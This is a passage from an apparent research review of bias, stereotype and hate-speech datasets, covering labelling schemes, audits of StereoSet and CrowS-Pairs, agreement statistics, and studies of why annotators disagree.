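Other schemes record how openly a text expresses abuse or a stereotype. *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!* (2020) introduced guidelines that separate explicit from implicit abuse and applied them to OLID, an existing dataset of offensive tweets. Pujari and colleagues (2022) used separate labels for explicit and implicit stereotypes. "Old people can't use computers" states a stereotype explicitly, while "He's 70, so I'll set up the computer for him" implies it.

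Under such a scheme both sentences contain a stereotype, while Shejole and Bhattacharyya would count only the first. A developer who merges the two datasets could move implicit stereotypes into "bias", but the categories don't match exactly because some implicit stereotypes may be about whole groups. Another option is to label each text separately for bias and for stereotypes. *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya, 2025) introduced a dataset with both kinds of label.

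### One sentence under eight schemes

The label for the sentence "Our new neighbour is from Mexico, so he's probably lazy" depends on the scheme. The table gives the label that each definition seems to imply.

| Scheme | Likely label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem | Hate speech | It negatively stereotypes a minority |
| HatEval | Hate speech | It links a person's origin to laziness |
| Davidson | Hate speech or neither | The annotator has to decide whether the writer meant to insult |
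| TRAC | Probably covert aggression | It is an attack without openly aggressive words |
| Perspective | Toxic or not toxic | The test is whether a rude comment would make people leave a discussion |
| Cignarella and colleagues | Stereotype | It ascribes a trait to someone because of his group |
| Shejole and Bhattacharyya | Bias | It applies a generalisation to one person |
| Explicit and implicit stereotypes | Implicit stereotype | The reader has to supply the belief about Mexicans |

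Small changes to the sentence affect some labels and not others. Changing it to "Mexicans are lazy" makes it a stereotype for Shejole and Bhattacharyya and an explicit stereotype in the last scheme, but the HatEval label stays the same. If it instead calls the neighbour "probably hard-working", it is no longer hate speech in HatEval, because it doesn't disparage anyone, but it still contains a stereotype by Cignarella and colleagues' definition.

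Merging HatEval's "hate speech" and another dataset's "stereotype" into one category would label insulting generalisations consistently, but the labels of favourable ones would depend on which dataset they came from.

### Asking which group a text targets

Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, tried to avoid these conflicts by labelling texts by the group they target, not by whether they are hateful, toxic or stereotyping. The sentence about the neighbour would get the label "nationality". They merged 46,781 texts from twelve English datasets and used nine labels: gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race or ethnicity, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. They chose these because anti-discrimination laws protect them, though the last two are protected only in some places.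 A text can have several labels, and a text with none counts as unbiased.

The sources disagreed about some groups, so Majumdar and colleagues wrote rules:

- Bias against Arab or Middle Eastern people counts as race. StereoSet already had it under race, but RedditBias, a dataset of Reddit comments, had it under religion. Only explicitly religious identities, such as Muslims, count as religion.
- Bias against Jewish people counts as both race and religion.
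- National identities such as Chinese or Mexican count as nationality, while Asian and Hispanic count as race.
- Bias against transgender people counts as gender, not sexual orientation. Bias against pregnant people also counts as gender, not physical appearance.

They applied these rules to the group labels in each source without having anyone reread the texts. They also had to decide what counted as biased. The table shows how they converted the seven sources whose treatment they describe in detail.

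| Source | Texts | Biased | Unbiased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ (question-answering test) | 7,843 | A story with an answer that fits a stereotype | A story with an answer that goes against one |
| HateXplain | 5,437 | Texts labelled hateful or offensive towards a group | Texts labelled "normal" |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 5,243 | Texts that most annotators found offensive | None |
| ImplicitHate | 2,876 | Hateful texts with a recorded target group | None |
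| ToxiGen (machine-written texts) | 2,096 | Texts that people rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for harm | Texts with lower ratings |
| StereoSet | 1,417 | An opening sentence with its stereotype | The same opening with its anti-stereotype |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1,278 | The more stereotyping sentence of each pair | None |

The other five sources needed only their group labels mapped. They are RedditBias (9,087 texts), WinoQueer (5,516 texts), and three tests of gender and occupation (5,988 texts in total).

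Majumdar and colleagues used 53% of the texts for training and 47% for testing. They then used a language model to score how similar the texts were in meaning, and removed 3,657 test texts that scored above 0.9 against a training text, where 1 means identical. If the 47% refers to the test set before this step, they removed about one test text in six. This makes the test harder, but it leaves near-duplicates within the training set, whose labels may contradict each other.

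### Detection results

Majumdar and colleagues got their best result for separating biased from unbiased texts by fine-tuning DeBERTa-v2-XL, a fairly small language model. It had an F1 of 0.94, missing 4.7% of biased texts and wrongly flagging 22.5% of unbiased ones. About 70% of the merged texts are biased, so a model that labelled every text biased would have an F1 of about 0.82. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.89 when its prompt contained ten similar labelled examples, but it wrongly flagged 56% of unbiased texts.

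The F1 of 0.94 also depends on the mix of sources. The Social Bias Inference Corpus, ImplicitHate and CrowS-Pairs supply 20% of the texts, all of them biased. DeBERTa scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on these sources, but a model that always answered "biased" would score 1.00. Its scores on sources with both biased and unbiased texts ranged from 0.77 on StereoSet to 1.00 on one of the occupation tests, which has very regular sentences. It scored 0.83 on ToxiGen and 0.85 on RedditBias. These lower scores are probably a better guide to its performance on varied text.

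Naming the right group was a separate difficulty. DeBERTa gave exactly the right set of labels for 77% of StereoSet texts and 72% of HateXplain texts. These figures almost certainly cover only biased texts, because on one occupation test the moderation model Llama Guard found no biased texts and got no exact matches. If unbiased texts had been included, each one it left unflagged should have counted as an exact match.

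Nationality consistently had the lowest F1 among the fine-tuned models, while socioeconomic status had the highest. Socioeconomic status is one of the rarer labels, so a lack of examples can't fully explain the difference. The rule about national identities may contribute, because a model has to label an insult about Chinese people as nationality bias and the same insult about Asian people as racial bias. Majumdar and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

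After Majumdar and colleagues made rare labels count for more in training, the share of biased texts that DeBERTa missed differed by 21 percentage points between the best- and worst-detected of the nine labels. Without that adjustment, the gap was 31 points.

About 12% of the biased texts target more than one kind of group, and the fine-tuned models did worse on these. DeBERTa's miss rate on texts that targeted both gender and sexual orientation differed by up to 28 points from its rate on texts that targeted only one of them. For gender and race, the gap was 31 points. RoBERTa-large, another small model, had gaps of 44 and 37 points, although its overall F1 was nearly as high as DeBERTa's. Llama 3.1 70B had smaller gaps, of 16 and 9 points, but it also flagged far more unbiased texts, and models that flag more texts tend to miss fewer biased ones.

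### Judgments that the group labels leave in place

The approach does remove some conflicts. A developer no longer has to decide whether Davidson's "offensive" matches another source's "toxic", and texts about Arabs have the same label whichever dataset they come from. But the labels don't identify the kind of harm. A threat against immigrants and a polite remark about their cooking could both get the label "nationality", so someone who wants to count stereotypes would need a second classifier.

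Majumdar and colleagues also had to decide how bad a text must be to count as biased, and they inherited a different threshold from each source. A favourable stereotype from StereoSet counts as biased. If HateXplain's annotators had found a similar sentence neither hateful nor offensive, they would have labelled it "normal", and the conversion would make it unbiased. Leaving out the inoffensive texts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus prevents the same contradiction there, but it also means that every text from that source is labelled biased.

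Anti-stereotypes count as unbiased, much as they became "neutral" in the Multi-Grain dataset. This is reasonable for "My professor is a Hispanic man. He is a legal citizen," but less so for some of the BBQ texts. In one story about a Mormon and an atheist, the answer is that the atheist has several wives. That text is labeled unbiased because the stereotype of having several wives is about Mormons. Another text, which says a Muslim man probably harassed a woman, is labeled biased, although the story supports the answer in both texts.

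The rules for labeling identity can also affect results that seem to describe the texts. Race and religion often appear together in the merged data, and Majumdar and colleagues note that many of these texts simply target Jewish people. If a rule gave such texts one label, fewer of the same texts would count as having several targets.

These rules are at least public and consistent, so other researchers can change them and train again. Someone still has to read the texts to check whether the original annotators identified the group correctly, and whether a text expresses any bias at all.

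## What item-by-item audits of the labels found

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, audited samples of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the two sources of the Multi-Grain dataset, and found faults in almost every item. They assessed the datasets as tests of language models, so many of the faults do not harm a classifier trained on single sentences, but others carry over into its training labels.

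### What a dataset measures and how well

The paper's title comes from a StereoSet item, listed under race, that opens with "I really like Norweigan salmon." In the stereotypical continuation, an exchange student becomes the star of art shows and drama performances, while in the anti-stereotypical one the student is the star of a football team.

Blodgett and colleagues used a distinction from the social sciences to describe what is wrong with the salmon item. The construct is what a dataset is meant to measure, here stereotyping. The operationalisation is how the dataset measures it, through its sentences, labels and scoring. The construct is unclear in this item because the item doesn't concern a disadvantaged group, and it's hard to say which racial stereotype it contains. The operationalisation has faults too: a spelling mistake, a nationality filed under race, an opening sentence about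 a fish, and continuations unrelated to that sentence. Correcting the spelling wouldn't make it any clearer which stereotype the item is about.

The auditors looked for signs that a dataset had no consistent definition, instead of judging it by a definition of their own. One such sign was a dataset that had items about Eritrea's weather alongside items about Eritreans.

Four of the paper's authors inspected items independently and merged their notes into one list of faults. They then used the list to code random samples, usually of 100 items. The audit also covered WinoBias and Winogender, which test whether a model links a pronoun to the right person when the sentence mentions an occupation.

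| Dataset | Items with no fault | Items with no fault or only basic ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StereoSet, fill-in-the-blank | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable from grammar | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needing world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Basic faults include typos, missing words and paired sentences on different topics. At least 90% of the sampled StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs items had more serious faults. Because the samples had only 100 items each, the true shares of fault-free items could be several points higher, but would still be low. The StereoSet samples came from 4,229 items, about a quarter of the number that Wu and colleagues converted for the Multi-Grain dataset, so the rest could be somewhat better or worse.

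The totals also depend on who does the coding. An in-house editor with annotation experience recoded the same samples and found only seven faults in the 120 Winogender items. At least 94% of those items were therefore fault-free by the editor's count, compared with 58% by Blodgett and colleagues' count. Part of the gap may come from a fault type that the editor's coding left out. Blodgett and colleagues regard the editor's counts as minimums, because people miss faults that aren't obvious to them. They give no agreement score for their own coding.

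### Which faults carry over to training

In StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the editor recorded an average of 1.6 to 1.8 faults per item. The table gives the editor's percentages for the main types of fault. The last column gives the inferred effect of each fault when a developer trains on a sentence taken out of its pair, a use the audit did not cover.

| Fault | Example | StereoSet, blank | StereoSet, next sentence | CrowS-Pairs | Effect on a single training sentence |
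| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No relevant or harmful stereotype | "The civil servant was a bureaucrat at heart" | 17% | 11% | 12% | The label "stereotype" may be wrong |
| Both sentences are stereotypes, or neither is | Bengali textiles are "rich" or "stimulating" | 6% | 1% | 33% | At least one of the two labels is wrong |
| Unclear role of the second sentence | It may contradict a stereotype, negate it or state a fact | 1% | 15% | 8% | "Neutral" or "anti-stereotype" covers different things |
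| Factual statement | "Most people there are Muslim", about Afghanistan | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | The label "stereotype" is wrong |
| Wrong kind of group | A country name listed under race | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | The group label is wrong |
| Group implied by a name | "Julius was the first prisoner to be shown to his new cell" | 0% | 0% | 7% | The label depends on guessing a race from a name |
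| Groups or traits that don't correspond | Stubborn "like an Italian" or "a spoiled brat" | 39% | 5% | 8% | Usually none |
| Different topics | Spain's bull runs or its technology | 32% | 49% | 10% | Usually none |
| Several changes at once | "He is Asian and nerdy" or "She is white and outgoing" | 0% | 14% | 16% | None |
| Unnatural wording | "Saudi arabian people wear hair" | 35% | 34% | 30% | The label may be right, but real posts look different |

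Apart from unnatural wording, the most common faults in StereoSet are pairs of sentences whose traits don't correspond or whose topics differ. These faults make it unfair to compare the probabilities that a language model gives to the two sentences, but each sentence can still have the right label. The audit therefore doesn't show that more than 90% of the training labels taken from StereoSet are wrong.

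The editor found no relevant or harmful stereotype in 11% to 17% of the items, but even those aren't all labelling errors. Blodgett and colleagues criticise a StereoSet item in which a mother is either "caring" or "mean", because it misses the harmful belief that mothers are more caring than fathers. For a classifier, though, "Mothers are caring" is a clear example of a stereotype, and Shejole and Bhattacharyya use it as one.

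A definition that requires harm and unequal power gives a higher error rate. The editor separately counted items that contained a meaningful stereotype but compared groups without an unequal relationship, and found 16%, 20% and 8% in the three samples. One such CrowS-Pairs item is about getting scammed by an Italian or a Californian estate agent. Many of these items would keep the label "stereotype" under a definition like Cignarella and colleagues', which doesn't require unequal power. Together with the items that had no meaningful stereotype, they make up 33% of the fill-in-the-blank sample, 31% of the next-sentence sample and 20% of the CrowS-Pairs sample.

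The effect of flawed CrowS-Pairs items on the labels also depends on how the pairs are converted into single sentences. In their 2024 version, Wu and colleagues kept only the more stereotyping sentence of each pair. That sentence can still have a correct label if both sentences in the pair are stereotypes, but if neither is, a sentence without a stereotype may enter the training set labelled "stereotype". The editor's 33% includes both cases without separating them.

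Keeping both sentences of each CrowS-Pairs pair would cause a different problem, because a classifier could learn that the word "white" means a sentence is harmless. CrowS-Pairs writers often used "white" as the default comparison, even for groups not defined by race. A partial search found that "white" replaced "poor" 18 times and "mentally ill" seven times.

A fault in the benchmark occasionally makes a converted label correct. For example, an anti-stereotype that only states a fact is a bad test item, but the Multi-Grain dataset correctly labels it "neutral" because it is factual.

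Shejole and Bhattacharyya found several of these faults still in the Expanded Multi-Grain dataset. "Sierra Leone is in africa" and "Jordan has many muslims in its society" both have the label "stereotype", although each only describes a country. "His grandmother is incredibly stupid" has the label "neutral". King and colleagues had changed the group label on most of StereoSet's "race" texts to "nationality". That change does not correct the label "stereotype" on a sentence about geography.

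Shejole and Bhattacharyya give examples without error rates, and their corrections are also open to dispute. They consider a text hateful for saying that the Bible contains a lot of violence, and object to its "neutral" label, but other readers might take the text as a description of a book. The insult to the grandmother is "bias" in their scheme, but a dataset that labels only generalisations about groups could reasonably call it neutral.

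The percentages from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs don't apply to the hate speech and toxicity datasets that Machlovi and colleagues merged. Those datasets consist largely of real posts, so they lack the faults that come from writing sentences in pairs. Estimating their error rates would require rereading samples from each dataset under its original guidelines.

### The CrowS-Pairs warning and the French revision

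Nangia, Vania and colleagues accepted the criticism of *CrowS-Pairs* (2020). They added a warning to the project's page that the dataset has significant problems with noise and reliability, and that it may not be a good indicator of social biases in language models. They still distribute the original 1,508 pairs there. The warning is about testing language models, so a developer looking for training data could easily decide it doesn't apply.

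For *French CrowS-Pairs*, Névéol, Dupont and colleagues (2022) translated 1,467 of the pairs into French and collected 212 new ones. According to the project page, they revised the English sentences before translating them to address the faults that Blodgett and colleagues had reported. While translating, they also found cultural references specific to the United States, which matters to anyone training a classifier for another country.

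The 2021 audit found at least one fault in 97% of its sample, and the French team kept 97% of the pairs, so the team must have mostly repaired pairs rather than removed them. Repairs work well for typos and mismatched groups, but less well for the CrowS-Pairs item about betting on a Scottish or American horse, which would need to become a different sentence to be about people. The revised English is probably a better source for a merged dataset than the original, but someone would need to code a new sample to find out how many faults remain.

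### Rewriting StereoSet as training data

Shejole and Bhattacharyya wanted sentences for training a classifier, so they read through StereoSet with that use in mind. Their dataset, StereoDetect, contains 9,112 sentences about professions, race, gender, religion and sexual orientation. They added several faults to the earlier list:

- The writer misunderstood the group. One item says that "Brahmin is a country in the middle east", presumably because the crowdworker confused Brahmins, a social class in India, with Bahrain.
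- The group changes between sentences. After "All males like to fish", the anti-stereotypical continuation is "Some girls like to fish also."
- The sentence is about a place. One item associates Britain with rain and fish and chips.
- The writer expresses a personal preference. An item about samurai continues with "we love to eat sushi and raw fish."

Each of these faults can give a single sentence the wrong label, so they matter more for training than many of the faults that affect only pairs. Shejole and Bhattacharyya don't report how common these single-sentence faults are.

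They removed unsuitable items and rewrote others as general statements that name the group. In an item about males, the continuation "They walk around as if they own everything" became "Males walk around as if they own everything." They left out the other continuation, "But we don't really know if they think that", because it wasn't an anti-stereotype.

Rewriting a sentence can also mean that its original label no longer fits. StereoSet's "The commander is sharp" became "Commanders are sharp". The crowdworkers had treated "sharp" as the stereotypical word for one commander, but the new sentence makes a claim about all commanders. An early version of the paper lists eight corrections as examples, and at least two are questionable. "The Japanese worker was quite smart" is still about one person, so by the researchers' definition it belongs under "bias". A sentence about gentlemen became "Commanders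 are nicest men", apparently through a copying error.

Shejole and Bhattacharyya also created 1,831 neutral sentences that mention a group, which StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs lack. They took facts from Wikipedia about subjects such as the origin of a religion or the qualifications for a job. They had GPT-4o turn facts into false statements, for example that Crimean Tatars are a Central African ethnic group. The guidelines count this statement as neutral because it expresses no opinion and doesn't generalise about people's character. Including false statements should discourage a classifier from treating every untrue claim about a group as a stereotype.

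Encyclopedic sentences look very different from short generalisations such as "Software developers are nerdy", so a classifier may recognise them by their style. BERT-large had an F1 of 0.99 on neutral sentences that mention a group and 0.58 on stereotypes. An everyday sentence such as "The older employees sit on the third floor" would be a harder test, but Wikipedia contains few like it.

### What the κ values of 0.87 and 0.91 cover

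Shejole and Bhattacharyya had three master's students check two parts of StereoDetect. They trained the students through individual discussions, and an expert reviewed the students' practice labels with them. The two agreement scores, both Fleiss' κ, come from different tasks with different rules for which sentences to keep.

| Part of StereoDetect | What annotators judged | Rule for keeping a sentence | κ |
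| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, written by GPT-4o from 272 stereotypes | Whether the sentence reverses the stereotype and generalises | At least two of three said yes | 0.87 |
| Neutral sentences that mention a group | Whether the sentence is neutral | All three said yes | 0.91 |
| Sentences rewritten from StereoSet | The researchers describe a manual check | They removed unsuitable sentences | Not reported |

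The highest score covers the Wikipedia material, and the sentences that were hardest to label have no score. Only the neutral sentences needed unanimous approval.

Both κ values must describe the candidate sentences before selection. All three annotators gave the same answer for every neutral sentence that was kept, so observed agreement and chance agreement would both be 1, and κ would be undefined (0/0). For the anti-stereotypes that were kept, "yes" would be the majority answer for every sentence, so κ would be undefined or slightly negative.

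Calculating κ after selection can be very misleading when a dataset keeps more than one category. If Haber and colleagues had kept only the 49.4% of comments on which all three annotators agreed, κ would have risen from 0.314 to 1 without any improvement in the annotators' work, and the dataset would have lost most of its difficult comments.

The unanimity rule in StereoDetect can't have removed many disputed sentences. When three annotators answer a yes-or-no question, the share of sentences with a split vote is 3p(1 − p)(1 − κ), where p is the overall share of "yes" answers. Since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, a κ of 0.91 means the annotators split on at most 7% of the neutral candidates. The limit for the anti-stereotypes is about 9%.

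Most of the hard cases were therefore missing before the annotators started. Removing the few disputed neutral sentences also took them out of the test set, so a high score on StereoDetect is weak evidence that a classifier can handle sentences on which careful readers disagree.

### How annotators can agree on an invalid label

Blodgett and colleagues call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Agreement scores are evidence of reliability. They can reveal bad labels but can't show that labels are good. Suppose every text has one correct answer out of two. Whenever two annotators disagree, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of texts, their average error rate is at least 10%. If they agree on every text, their error rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because they could be making the same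 mistakes.

Labels based on comparisons between sentences can easily be wrong for a sentence on its own. People shown the StereoSet item about the civil servant would probably agree that "bureaucrat" is a more stereotypical word than "bee keeper". That agreement doesn't make "The civil servant was a bureaucrat at heart" a stereotype when it appears alone in a training set.

Annotators can also agree because they answer a narrower question than the label's definition requires. Shejole and Bhattacharyya define an anti-stereotype as a generalisation that society never expects about a group. For the LGBTQ+ sentences, annotators judged only whether each one reversed the original and was a generalisation. The example in the annotation guidelines is "LGBTQ+ individuals are resilient, confident, and find strength in their authentic selves."

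All three annotators could correctly accept that sentence. But if many people in the United States already see LGBTQ+ people as resilient, the sentence expresses a favourable stereotype by the researchers' definition, and the label "anti-stereotype" is wrong. Testing that part of the definition would mean asking people in the United States how widely others there hold the belief. The label could fail this test even with a κ of 1 on the original question.

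## Studies of who disagrees about bias and why

Researchers study why annotators disagree by surveying them about their backgrounds and beliefs, then comparing the answers with each person's labels. Rereading a text can show that its label is doubtful, but not why annotators disagreed about it. Most of these survey studies concern toxicity and hate speech, so the effects of background and belief may be larger or smaller for stereotypes.

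### Annotators' beliefs and their ratings

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 people in the United States each rate the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swear words that didn't refer to any group. The participants also answered questions about their identity and seven attitudes. The scale for racist beliefs, for example, measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

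The table shows how strongly some of these attitudes correlated with each person's average rating. A dash means the researchers reported no significant correlation.

| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | African American English, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
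| Support for unrestricted speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Measured by squared correlation, racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in racism ratings of anti-Black posts, but less than 1% of the variation in ratings of posts in African American English. The one-third figure would probably be lower for single labels, because averaging five ratings evens out occasional errors.

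Ratings varied less with race than with beliefs. Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59 among white participants, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white participant about 58% of the time. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts, or in how offensive they found African American English. Recruiting annotators by race alone would therefore miss much of the variation associated with beliefs.

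In a second study, Sap and colleagues took 571 posts from existing datasets and had six people rate each one: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants. People with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist. This time, conservatives also found posts in African American English more offensive, although some of these posts contained swearing or slurs, which the first study had kept separate.

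The researchers also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, the toxicity classifier. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. Both correlations are weak and the difference between them just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), so this is only tentative evidence that Perspective reflects the views of the first group more than those of the second.

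Participants gave their own opinions without a definition to apply. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that annotators who follow a strict rule might differ less, but they point out that earlier studies found bias against African American English even in some datasets with detailed definitions.

### From annotators' stereotypes to a classifier's errors

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues tested whether stereotypes influence individual labels, majority votes and the errors of trained classifiers. They relied on a theory from social psychology that stereotypes vary mainly in how warm and how competent a group seems.

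In the first of their three studies, 857 American adults rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals, on scales from 1 to 8. Ratings for friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness measured warmth, and a rating for intelligence measured competence. The participants then read a definition of hate speech and labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. The researchers had chosen posts on which earlier annotators had disagreed strongly.

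Participants gave 3% more "hate speech" labels to posts about a group for each point higher they rated that group's competence. This effect is small: someone who labelled three of the seven posts about a group as hateful would label about 0.7 more if their competence rating rose from 1 to 8. Each extra point was also associated with 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. The printed formula for disagreement counts agreement, but this is presumably a misprint, since the paper treats the result as disagreement throughout. Perceived warmth had no significant effect on either measure.

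The second study used the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts labelled by 18 trained annotators. These annotators hadn't rated the groups, so Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues estimated stereotypes from language. They used word vectors trained on Wikipedia to measure how close each group's name was to lists of words about warmth and competence. "Man" was the closest to competence, with a score of 0.22.

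Annotators disagreed less about posts that mentioned groups with higher competence or warmth scores. A 0.1 increase in competence score was associated with about 41% lower odds of disagreement. Posts about groups with higher competence scores were also less likely to have a majority label of "hate speech", which was the reverse of the pattern among the untrained participants.

The researchers suggest two explanations. The trained annotators were mostly young, educated and liberal, and their training had made them more alert to attacks on marginalised groups. Alternatively, Gab users may have written more hateful posts about groups with low competence scores. The first study avoided this problem by having everyone label the same posts, with equal numbers about each group, but the second can't separate the annotators' stereotypes from the content of the posts.

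In the third study, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier 100 times each, using a different random 80% of the posts in the corpus each time. The classifiers performed poorly, with average F1 scores of 0.48 for BERT, 0.48 for RoBERTa and 0.35 for a simpler model based on word frequencies. All three wrongly flagged posts as hateful more often when the posts mentioned a group with low warmth or competence scores. BERT and the simpler model missed more hate speech when the group had a low competence score, while RoBERTa missed more when the score was high.

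The paper reports that BERT's false positives fell by about 20% for each one-point rise in competence. The size of this effect is hard to interpret because the highest score in the second study was only 0.22, so a one-point rise makes sense only if the researchers rescaled the scores. Results for individual groups can also depend on very few posts. BERT wrongly flagged every non-hateful post that mentioned "bisexual", but only 3% of those that mentioned "Buddhist". The rarest term, "non-binary", appeared in 13 test predictions. Each post would be in the test set in about 20 of 100 runs, so those 13 predictions almost certainly concern a single post.

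The researchers counted an error whenever a classifier disagreed with the majority vote. If two annotators called a post harmless and one called it hateful, flagging it counted as a false positive. More errors are therefore likely for groups whose posts divide annotators, even if the classifier has learned no stereotype about them.

### Disagreement in the Social Bias Inference Corpus

The Social Bias Inference Corpus supplied texts to the two largest merged datasets described earlier, by Machlovi and colleagues and by Majumdar and colleagues. To build the corpus, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (*Social Bias Frames*, 2019) collected 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites and had three annotators label each post. Developers usually convert the judgment in the first row of the table into a training label.

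| Question | Pairs of annotators who agreed | Krippendorff's alpha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could the post offend anyone? | 76% | 0.51 |
| Did the author mean to offend? | 75% | 0.46 |
| Is it lewd or sexual? | 94% | 0.62 |
| Does it target a group, not just an individual? | 74% | 0.48 |
| Which group does it target? | 80% | 0.50 |
| Does the author belong to that group? | 94% | 0.17 |

Annotators agreed equally often on lewdness and on the author's membership of the group, but alpha was much lower for membership. Only about 5% of answers to the membership question were "yes", so most of that agreement could have arisen by chance.

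Annotators answered the questions about groups and stereotypes only if they had said that a post might be offensive. Someone who considered "Asian people are good at math" inoffensive could not have recorded the stereotype. A developer can't tell from the answers whether that annotator missed the stereotype or noticed it and found it harmless.

The annotators lived in the United States and Canada, were 82% white and 4% Black, and had an average age of 36. If they had all done the same amount of work and the researchers had assigned posts at random, about 55% of posts would have had three white annotators, and about 12% would have had at least one Black annotator. *Annotators with Attitudes* also lists the corpus among datasets whose creators selected crowdworkers for their liberal ideology. Agreement might have been lower in a more varied pool.

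Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, tested whether annotators' backgrounds help predict when they will disagree. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on five datasets, including this corpus, to predict either whether annotators would disagree or what share of them would be in the minority. Predictions were better when the model received details about the annotators, such as gender, ethnicity and education, than when it received only the text.

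Being able to predict that annotators will disagree doesn't explain why they do. One post in the corpus claims that abortion, contraception and feminism all serve a plan to reduce the population. Two white women called it inoffensive and a Hispanic woman called it offensive. All three were between 29 and 34 and described themselves as liberal or moderately liberal. Ethnicity is the most visible difference between them, but a single vote can't show that it was the reason they disagreed.

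Wan and colleagues also gave the model 28 invented annotator profiles, combining four genders with seven ethnicities. They took the text itself to be controversial if the predicted disagreement barely changed across profiles, and attributed the disagreement more to who was on the panel if it changed a lot. But nobody with those profiles had read the texts, so the results show what the model had learned about each group, which may be very little for groups with few annotators.

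In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), Zhang and Çöltekin tried to predict disagreement from the text alone. The correlation between the spread of ratings their models predicted for each text and the actual spread was 0.34 to 0.39 for the Social Bias Inference Corpus, 0.42 to 0.45 for a hate speech dataset and 0.29 to 0.31 for a toxicity dataset.

On the toxicity dataset, the models had an F1 of 0.92 for predicting whether a text had any disagreement. A model that always predicted disagreement would also score 0.92, because about 85% of the texts had some.

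Zhang and Çöltekin also proposed an "opposition index" to separate mild differences from opposite views:

index = 2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

Six annotators in the corpus rated an April Fools' Day joke about Donald Trump and fake news. Three rated it offensive, three rated it inoffensive and none chose "maybe", so its index is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. If all six had chosen "maybe", the index would be 0. For texts with an index near 1, the models typically predicted an index of only about 0.4.

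Some of the missing information may be about the annotators, but small panels also limit how accurate any prediction can be. Suppose 20% of all possible annotators would call a text offensive. Three chosen at random would still all agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), so a model that correctly identified the text as controversial would seem wrong about half the time. The modest correlations therefore don't show that most disagreement comes from annotators' identities.

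### Telling group differences from individual ones

Two Republicans may rate a comment differently from two Democrats simply because individuals differ. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by comparing how well each group's members agree with one another and how well they agree with everyone else. It corrects both figures for chance and divides the first by the second. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with their own group than with outsiders.

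Small groups can get high or low ratios by chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation for random groups of the same size. If random groups often have ratios as high as the Democrats', there is little reason to think that being a Democrat matters.

They applied the method to offensiveness ratings of 2,338 YouTube comments on American news videos and to toxicity ratings of 5,000 social media comments. The last column shows the ratio after they removed raters with low quality scores.

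| Comments | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio | Ratio after removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube | Democrats | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| YouTube | Republicans | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| YouTube | Independents | 0.21 | 0.18 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Social media | Democrats | 0.28 | 0.26 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Social media | Republicans | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
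| Social media | Independents | 0.29 | 0.27 | 1.10 | 1.01 |

Agreement was low both across and within groups. A Democrat's rating predicts another Democrat's rating only slightly better than anyone else's rating does. A group can have a distinctive average rating while its members disagree about most borderline comments, so replacing an annotator with another from the same group doesn't preserve the first annotator's view.

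The results for Republicans also depended on very few people. When the researchers removed 17 of the raters of social media comments (out of at most 1,250), 12 of them Republicans, Republicans went from having the lowest within-group agreement to having the highest, at 0.31. The quality score measures how often a rater agrees with others, so the 12 may have been careless, or careful but with unusual opinions.

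Pandita and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on the significance tests. On the YouTube comments, removing low-scoring raters made seven results significant and seven others no longer significant, about as many changes as chance would produce. The results for women also differed between the two datasets, with women agreeing with one another less than typical random groups did on the YouTube comments and more on the social media comments.

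For the YouTube comments, raters also predicted what people with different politics would find offensive. Democrats were worse than Independents at predicting Republicans' majority answers, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.25 compared with 0.35. This is a problem for questions that ask annotators to guess how other people would react, such as "Could this offend anyone?" in the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

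### The dispute over what disagreement means

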